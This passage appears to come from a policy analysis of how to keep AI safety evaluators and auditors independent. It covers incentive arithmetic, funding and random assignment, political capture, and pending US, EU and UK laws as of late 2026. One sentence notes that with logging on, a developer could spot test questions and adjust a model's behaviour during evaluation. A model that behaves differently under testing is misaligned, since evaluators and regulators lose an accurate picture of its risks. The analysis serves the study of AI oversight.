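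First suppose that the developer chooses and pays both evaluators. Each expects five more contracts from the developer, together worth $500,000 in profit, but would lose them by reporting frankly. If an evaluator softens its report, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out and that it will lose other business worth $1 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Softening the report therefore leaves it $400,000 better off. Both evaluators have this incentive, and the developer picked them with their past reports in mind, so it gets two mild reports without offering a bribe.

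Now suppose that an independent body draws the two evaluators by lot from an approved list and pays them from a fund. Future assignments are also drawn by lot, so a frank report doesn't reduce an evaluator's chance of getting more work. The body has a third team repeat the work in a random 20% of cases and whenever the two reports disagree. An evaluator caught softening a report loses its place on the list, and with it the $1 million profit from ten future assignments.

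An evaluator who expects its partner to be frank would lose that $1 million for certain by softening its own report. If it is sure that the partner will soften too, the expected loss is only $200,000. The developer could therefore persuade both to soften their reports with secret favours worth a little over $200,000 each, if each trusted the other to go along. A company about to launch a major product could easily afford that. Random assignment removes the automatic reward for leniency, but the body still has to stop the developer from offering other rewards, such as consulting contracts and jobs.

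The evaluators may also skip the work. If both declare the model safe without testing it, each saves $400,000 and risks an expected loss of only $200,000. To deter this, the body could repeat the work in more than 40% of cases, or it could pay more. A fee of $600,000 would double the profit on each assignment, and so double the value of a place on the list to $2 million. The expected loss from cheating would then equal the $400,000 saved, and any higher fee would make honest work the better choice. High profits can help keep a rating agency honest in the same way. If a fund always hired the cheapest evaluators, they would lose little by being caught.

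### Proposals for AI

Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, with stricter independence rules at higher levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | Rough cost | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks or months on one AI system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest |
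| 2 (moderate) | At least several months, including a review of company practices | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, income from a range of sources, disclosed contract terms |
| 3 (high) | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Someone other than the company pays |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies |

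Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Companies could therefore keep paying their auditors for now, since the ban on this starts at the third level. That level was not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, but they called for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of that year. In November, OpenAI was still choosing its own embedded evaluators.

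An appendix to their paper lists possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk fields and a levy on the whole industry. It recommends none because there is little evidence on which works best. If AI companies had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of just 0.1% would pay for about 100 audits at the second level.

Industries have also set up inspection systems without waiting for the state. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, as Germany's well-known inspection organisations are called. An association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money if it passes a bad one.

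Brundage and colleagues likewise see insurers as natural funders of audits because they need to know the true risk. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it has to cover. If its policy covers losses only up to $1 billion, it has little financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a far worse one. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excluded those risks would have no reason to pay for an audit.

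Random assignment is harder for AI evaluators than it was for auditors in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and fewer can test one for both biological and cyber risks. A separate draw for each subject might leave only two or three candidates per draw. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit embedded evaluators.

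Copying Gujarat's accuracy bonus in AI evaluations would be risky. Pollution readings from the same chimney should be similar, but a skilled AI evaluator may find an ability in a model that a second team misses when it repeats the tests. A bonus for matching the second team would then penalize the better evaluator. It would be safer to check whether the second team can reproduce a result from the first evaluator's records.

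Other rules would make it harder for a developer to reward evaluators in secret. Brundage and colleagues want strict limits on consulting and other services that auditors sell, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Because experts are scarce, recent company employees could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit.

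Brundage and colleagues would also like auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual limit on fees from a single client is 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly total. An evaluator that worked only for five AI companies would exceed both limits even if each paid an equal 20%, and Brundage and colleagues admit that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. A common fund wouldn't solve this, because the evaluator would then depend on the fund.

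The auditors also need oversight. The paper's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An AI version would set standards, inspect auditors' work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would help distinguish honest disagreement from leniency.

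The people behind these proposals have interests of their own. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that could win auditing contracts. These organisations would gain less from the proposals for outside payment, random selection and inspection, which would limit their freedom to bargain with clients.

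### Political control of the fund

Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers gives power to whoever runs the fund. If a government runs it, a minister who can't dictate a report may still be able to decide which evaluators are eligible. This is easy to overlook because the draw can remain random.

Suppose there are ten evaluators on the list, and two would write whatever the government wanted. The chance of drawing both for the same model is 1 in 45. If officials find reasons to remove five of the other eight, the chance rises to 1 in 10. They could justify the removals by requiring stricter security clearance or banning foreign staff, and these may be sensible policies. An independent body should therefore decide who is eligible, and publish its reasons whenever it removes someone.

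An industry fund would shield the evaluator from pressure by ministers, but not from the companies' shared interests. A single developer would struggle to punish an evaluator for a harsh report, but developers as a group might prefer easier tests. If contributions were voluntary, the largest contributor could also threaten to leave. Setting contributions by a fixed formula and collecting them several years in advance would weaken that threat. It would also help a public fund survive budget cuts by a hostile government.

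Brundage and colleagues propose that the body overseeing auditors draw money from diverse sources and that several governments have the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government can capture it. They would also give a significant share of the seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. If any government could remove any member, each added government would be another that could stop the board's work, as Russia's vetoes stopped the chemical weapons investigation in Syria. Letting each government remove only its own appointee would allow the rest of the board to carry on.

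One body could also pay the evaluators, another draw the lots and a third repeat the tests. A minister who controlled the money could then cut the system's funding but could not choose a friendly evaluator, and an industry body that influenced the draw would still have its evaluator's results checked by a team it had not picked. This would cost more and take longer to arrange, which is a drawback when a company wants to release a model in three weeks.

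The developer would also have to admit whichever evaluators the lottery picked. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but about 30% of the plants in the experiment still did not submit one in the first year.

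## Legal protection against interference

Few AI developers have a legal duty comparable to that of polluting plants in Gujarat, which had to submit an audit. No statute sets out the work of the American or British institute, protects its director or requires it to publish. Each legal protection deals with only one or two kinds of pressure, and many were still drafts in late 2026.

### Which rules are law

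Of the governments discussed so far, the EU has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, order them to correct problems and fine them, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Some American states have passed laws ahead of Congress, and Tam lists the main ones in *United States*. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois audits concern compliance, so an auditor can check whether a company has met its obligations without running any new test on a model.

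Congress had passed no law of this kind by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
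- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking expert advice on its text in mid-November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Democrats will control Congress from January and may get some Republican help, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

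A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, deals with the American testing centre itself. The House Science Committee took it up in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor.

### A mandate in statute

Congress has never authorised the American centre, so the Trump administration could reorganise it without a new law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to maintain a centre inside NIST with duties listed in law. Transformer argued that this would help protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

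Two of the provisions address problems that have already occurred. The centre would have to evaluate American systems as well as those of foreign adversaries, so an administration could not lawfully confine it to Chinese models. Its director would also have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Officials could still ignore the assessments, as they seem to have done in June, but they could no longer exclude the director from the process.

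The mandate would expire five years after the bill became law. Congress could then close a centre that had failed, but a director approaching the deadline would have a reason not to offend anyone whose vote might be needed to renew it.

The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on these models, gets its powers from the AI Act. EU legislators can change the Act, but they must do so openly. They have already used an amending package, the "AI Omnibus", to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

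### Dismissal and money

A mandate protects the institution but not its director. The House Science Committee text requires a qualified director but sets no term of office or limits on dismissal, so the White House could remove a director after four days, as it did with Collin Burns. A fixed term that runs past the next election, with dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct, would make early removal harder.

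In the United States, legal limits on dismissing the director of a testing centre may not survive in court. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the sole head of a powerful consumer-finance agency. The Court left room to protect lower-ranking officers who have limited duties and make no policy. The director of a centre that only tests and reports might fit that description, though a president's lawyers would surely dispute it.

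Congress could instead require notice and reasons for removals, as it already does for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president must notify Congress 30 days before removing one. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Politicians can punish an evaluator more quietly by cutting its budget. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of what UK AISI reportedly gets. An authorisation only permits funding, and Congress would still decide each year how much to appropriate, so the centre's managers would still worry about the next budget. The bill grew out of a much larger draft that would have authorised $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes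 new federal AI governance framework*). Transformer reported that a House procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million. Congress would have to appropriate several years' money in advance to remove the yearly threat.

### A right of access

Evaluators with a legal right to test a model don't have to worry about not being invited back. The EU comes closest to providing such a right. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Detailed rules on access, the selection of experts and confidentiality entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

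*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) examines the draft regulation that the Commission proposed in March. The draft would have entitled the Commission to a model's weights, the systems that run it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could also have ordered the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal the tests. With such logging on, a developer could read the test questions as they arrived and adjust the model's behaviour to suit them.

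Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thought the draft was too weak on the independence of the experts. It treated their ownership, management and contractual ties over the previous 12 months only as factors to take into account. The EU's medicines agency bars its experts from having worked for the industry in the previous three years, and its food safety authority makes its experts declare interests from the previous five years. The draft also left out research grants and free computing, the sort of tie that METR discloses. Uuk wanted experts not to work for AI developers for 12 months after an appointment, which would address the temptation to favour a future employer. He also conceded that there are few qualified people, and would have let experts come straight from industry until August 2028.

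The EU's right of access may not cover the models that matter most for pre-deployment testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is still in development, or that a model offered only to American customers, as Mythos 5.1 was at first, isn't on the European market.

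The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap, but signing is voluntary. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta did not sign.

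A government with a right of access can also come under pressure not to use it. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An American developer that cannot lawfully refuse the Commission access can still ask its own government to threaten tariffs.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators access to models before companies deployed them, even internally. The American centre would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but foreign institutes would not gain access, and the American government could easily suppress a finding that only it could make. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section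 Summary* (2026), which describes the July version). Each developer would need only one verifier, so the law would not produce joint evaluations unless Congress required two.

### A duty to publish by a set date

Officials reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing, and the centre broke no law by obeying. If a statute had required it to publish within, say, 30 days of a model's release, the order would have been unlawful and the missing report would have been obvious on the 31st day.

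Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish evaluations when the director thinks it appropriate, but has no duty to do so. This at least gives the decision to the director and not to the White House, but an official who can dismiss the director can influence it.

Another clause could do more damage, because it would bar the centre from making public any information that a company had provided for its work unless the company consented. This may cover only documents such as training records, but a broad reading could extend it to whatever the centre learned from a model that the company had supplied. That reading would give the company a statutory veto over publication of American findings about its own model and of any joint text that relied on them. A foreign partner with its own results and its own contract could still publish.

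The FRONTIER Act would also require publication, though of a narrower kind of document. Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, and a redacted version of the report would become public. Copies would go to the Commerce Department, the US attorney general and the attorneys general of any states that asked for them. This wide distribution protects well against suppression, because no single official could withhold every copy. Outsiders would probably be more interested in the verifier's continuing assessment of whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, but the sponsors' summary mentions no duty to publish it.

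Uuk found nothing in the EU's March draft about publishing evaluation results, and asked that a redacted summary of each evaluation be published. He also thought the length of an evaluation should depend on how complex and risky the model is. A publication deadline is of little use to evaluators who get four days to test a model.

When findings are too dangerous to publish, a statute could require the evaluator to announce that it has finished the test, what the withheld findings are about, and who ordered them withheld.

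### Protection for staff who speak to evaluators

European regulators can interview a company's employees during an investigation (Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). An employee who answers their questions can defend the disclosure to a manager more easily than one who volunteers the same information informally. The European Commission has also opened a confidential channel for workers in the industry to report suspected violations.

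US state laws offer some protection. Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company.

METR and Redwood Research are none of these, so even a generous whistleblower law might not cover an OpenAI employee's conversations with them, although OpenAI had invited them in. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a right to see records, but the sponsors' summary lists no protection for the employees who explain those records. Congress could protect these employees by treating licensed verifiers, like regulators, as lawful recipients of safety information. Companies would reasonably want limits, such as a bar on passing along trade secrets unrelated to risk.

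### The executives' pledge

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

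The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026)). Trump called it "morally binding". Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, a developer that broke the verification rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The pledge has had some effect. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside auditors. A company that ignored it would be embarrassed in front of customers and the president. But the pledge gives the auditor no secure appointment, no right to particular records and no right to publish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly firm and withholding its report. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these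 steps into law, which will make it awkward for them to oppose outside audits in principle.

### What binds governments to each other

National laws can protect each partner in a joint evaluation, but they don't oblige the partners to work together. The British and American institutes cooperate under a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what two parties intend to do without creating a legal duty. Either institute can therefore stop sharing results at any time, and the other can't challenge the decision in court.

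The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the American centre share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those of foreign adversaries. This would protect the centre from the charge that it lacked authority to cooperate, but a minister could still end the cooperation because the bill only permits it.

A treaty would bind governments more firmly, but it takes years to negotiate. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and the British government must normally put one before Parliament for 21 sitting days. For joint evaluation, a treaty's main advantage would be a notice period before a country could withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the OPCW operates, requires 90 days' notice. The British and American institutes have published each of their joint reports within a month of the model's release, so 90 days would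 give partners ample time to finish a report already under way.

Two partner institutes could get much of this protection without a treaty by exchanging complete results each day of testing and agreeing in writing that each may keep and publish the results it holds. A partner that withdrew could then take its name off the report but not take back the data. The agreement would still not be enforceable, but the other institute would no longer need a court to obtain or publish the results.

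On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 usually issues political declarations, which have no more legal force than a memorandum. A compact could still help if it committed governments to leave each other's institutes free to test and publish, because a government that broke that promise would have to explain itself to the other members. A compact that merely endorsed independent checks would have allowed the White House's request to keep new models from UK AISI until American testing was complete.

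### Who holds a protected evaluator to account

Voters cannot hold an evaluator to account if it has guaranteed funding, the right to publish and a director protected from dismissal. If it exaggerates a danger, an elected government may be unable to correct the error before it causes harm. The evaluator could also fall under the influence of people outside ministers' control. Rules against political interference would not stop AI evaluators, who form a small profession, from appointing, reviewing and praising one another.

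Industry could gain influence too. In July the Trump administration was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. It would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would have jointly set safety standards (Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*). Such a body might resist pressure from a president but have trouble resisting pressure from its members. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, raised the same concern about an earlier plan for a joint working group, which she thought could not be independent of the companies that helped design it. She noted that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly to the private sector.

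A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, also warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

Legislatures can supply some of the missing accountability. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a yearly account of the American centre's budget, goals and measures of success. Legislators have their own interests, including data centres in their districts, but a public hearing leaves a record, unlike a private call from a minister.

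Courts can more easily stop an official from abusing power than expose one who ignores a warning. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days after a full written finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Anthropic's own draft bill would go further by leaving the suspension to a federal judge, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither account of the bills describes a way for an outsider to challenge an official who received an alarming report and did nothing.

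Other scientists are the best judges of whether a test was sound. The EU has a panel of 60 independent experts to support its enforcement, and a second institute can check a test more thoroughly by repeating it. Peer review protects less well against capture by the profession, since the reviewers belong to it. Including statisticians and security testers who have never worked on AI safety would help, as would publishing enough data for critics to redo the analysis.

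The objection is much weaker if the evaluator only measures and elected officials decide. A false alarm from a body that cannot block a model does limited harm, because ministers can read it, ask a second institute and reject the advice in public. The AI Security and Innovation Act keeps to this division by denying the centre's director any power to regulate. The SAFE AI Act, however, would let the centre both test a developer's models and limit how fast they improve. An institution with that much power needs closer political supervision, which would also bring the supervisors closer to its findings. Congress could avoid the problem by giving the two jobs to separate bodies and letting the testers publish their findings regardless of what the regulators decide.

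### Protections in place in December 2026

| Protection | Pressure it answers | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory mandate | Reorganisation or closure by ministers | EU AI Office; not the American or British institute | AI Security and Innovation Act, for five years |
| Fixed term and limits on dismissal | Removal of an unwelcome director | None at the American centre | None in the AI Security and Innovation Act |
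| Multi-year money | Threats to the next budget | None at the American centre | Authorisation to 2032, with yearly votes on the money |
| Legal right of access | Refusal by the developer | EU, probably not for all unreleased models | SAFE AI Act for government evaluators; FRONTIER Act for private verifiers |
| Compulsory outside audit | A developer's choice to have none | Illinois has passed a law, but audits start in 2028; the September pledge is voluntary | FRONTIER Act, yearly |
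| Duty to publish by a set date | Orders to stay silent | None for the American centre | FRONTIER Act, for redacted compliance audits only |
| Protection for staff | Retaliation by employers | EU reporting channel and some state laws, with doubtful cover for talks with private evaluators | None in the FRONTIER Act summary |
| Binding agreement between states | Withdrawal by a partner | None between the British and American institutes, which have only a memorandum | Manchester Compact, with its legal force undecided |
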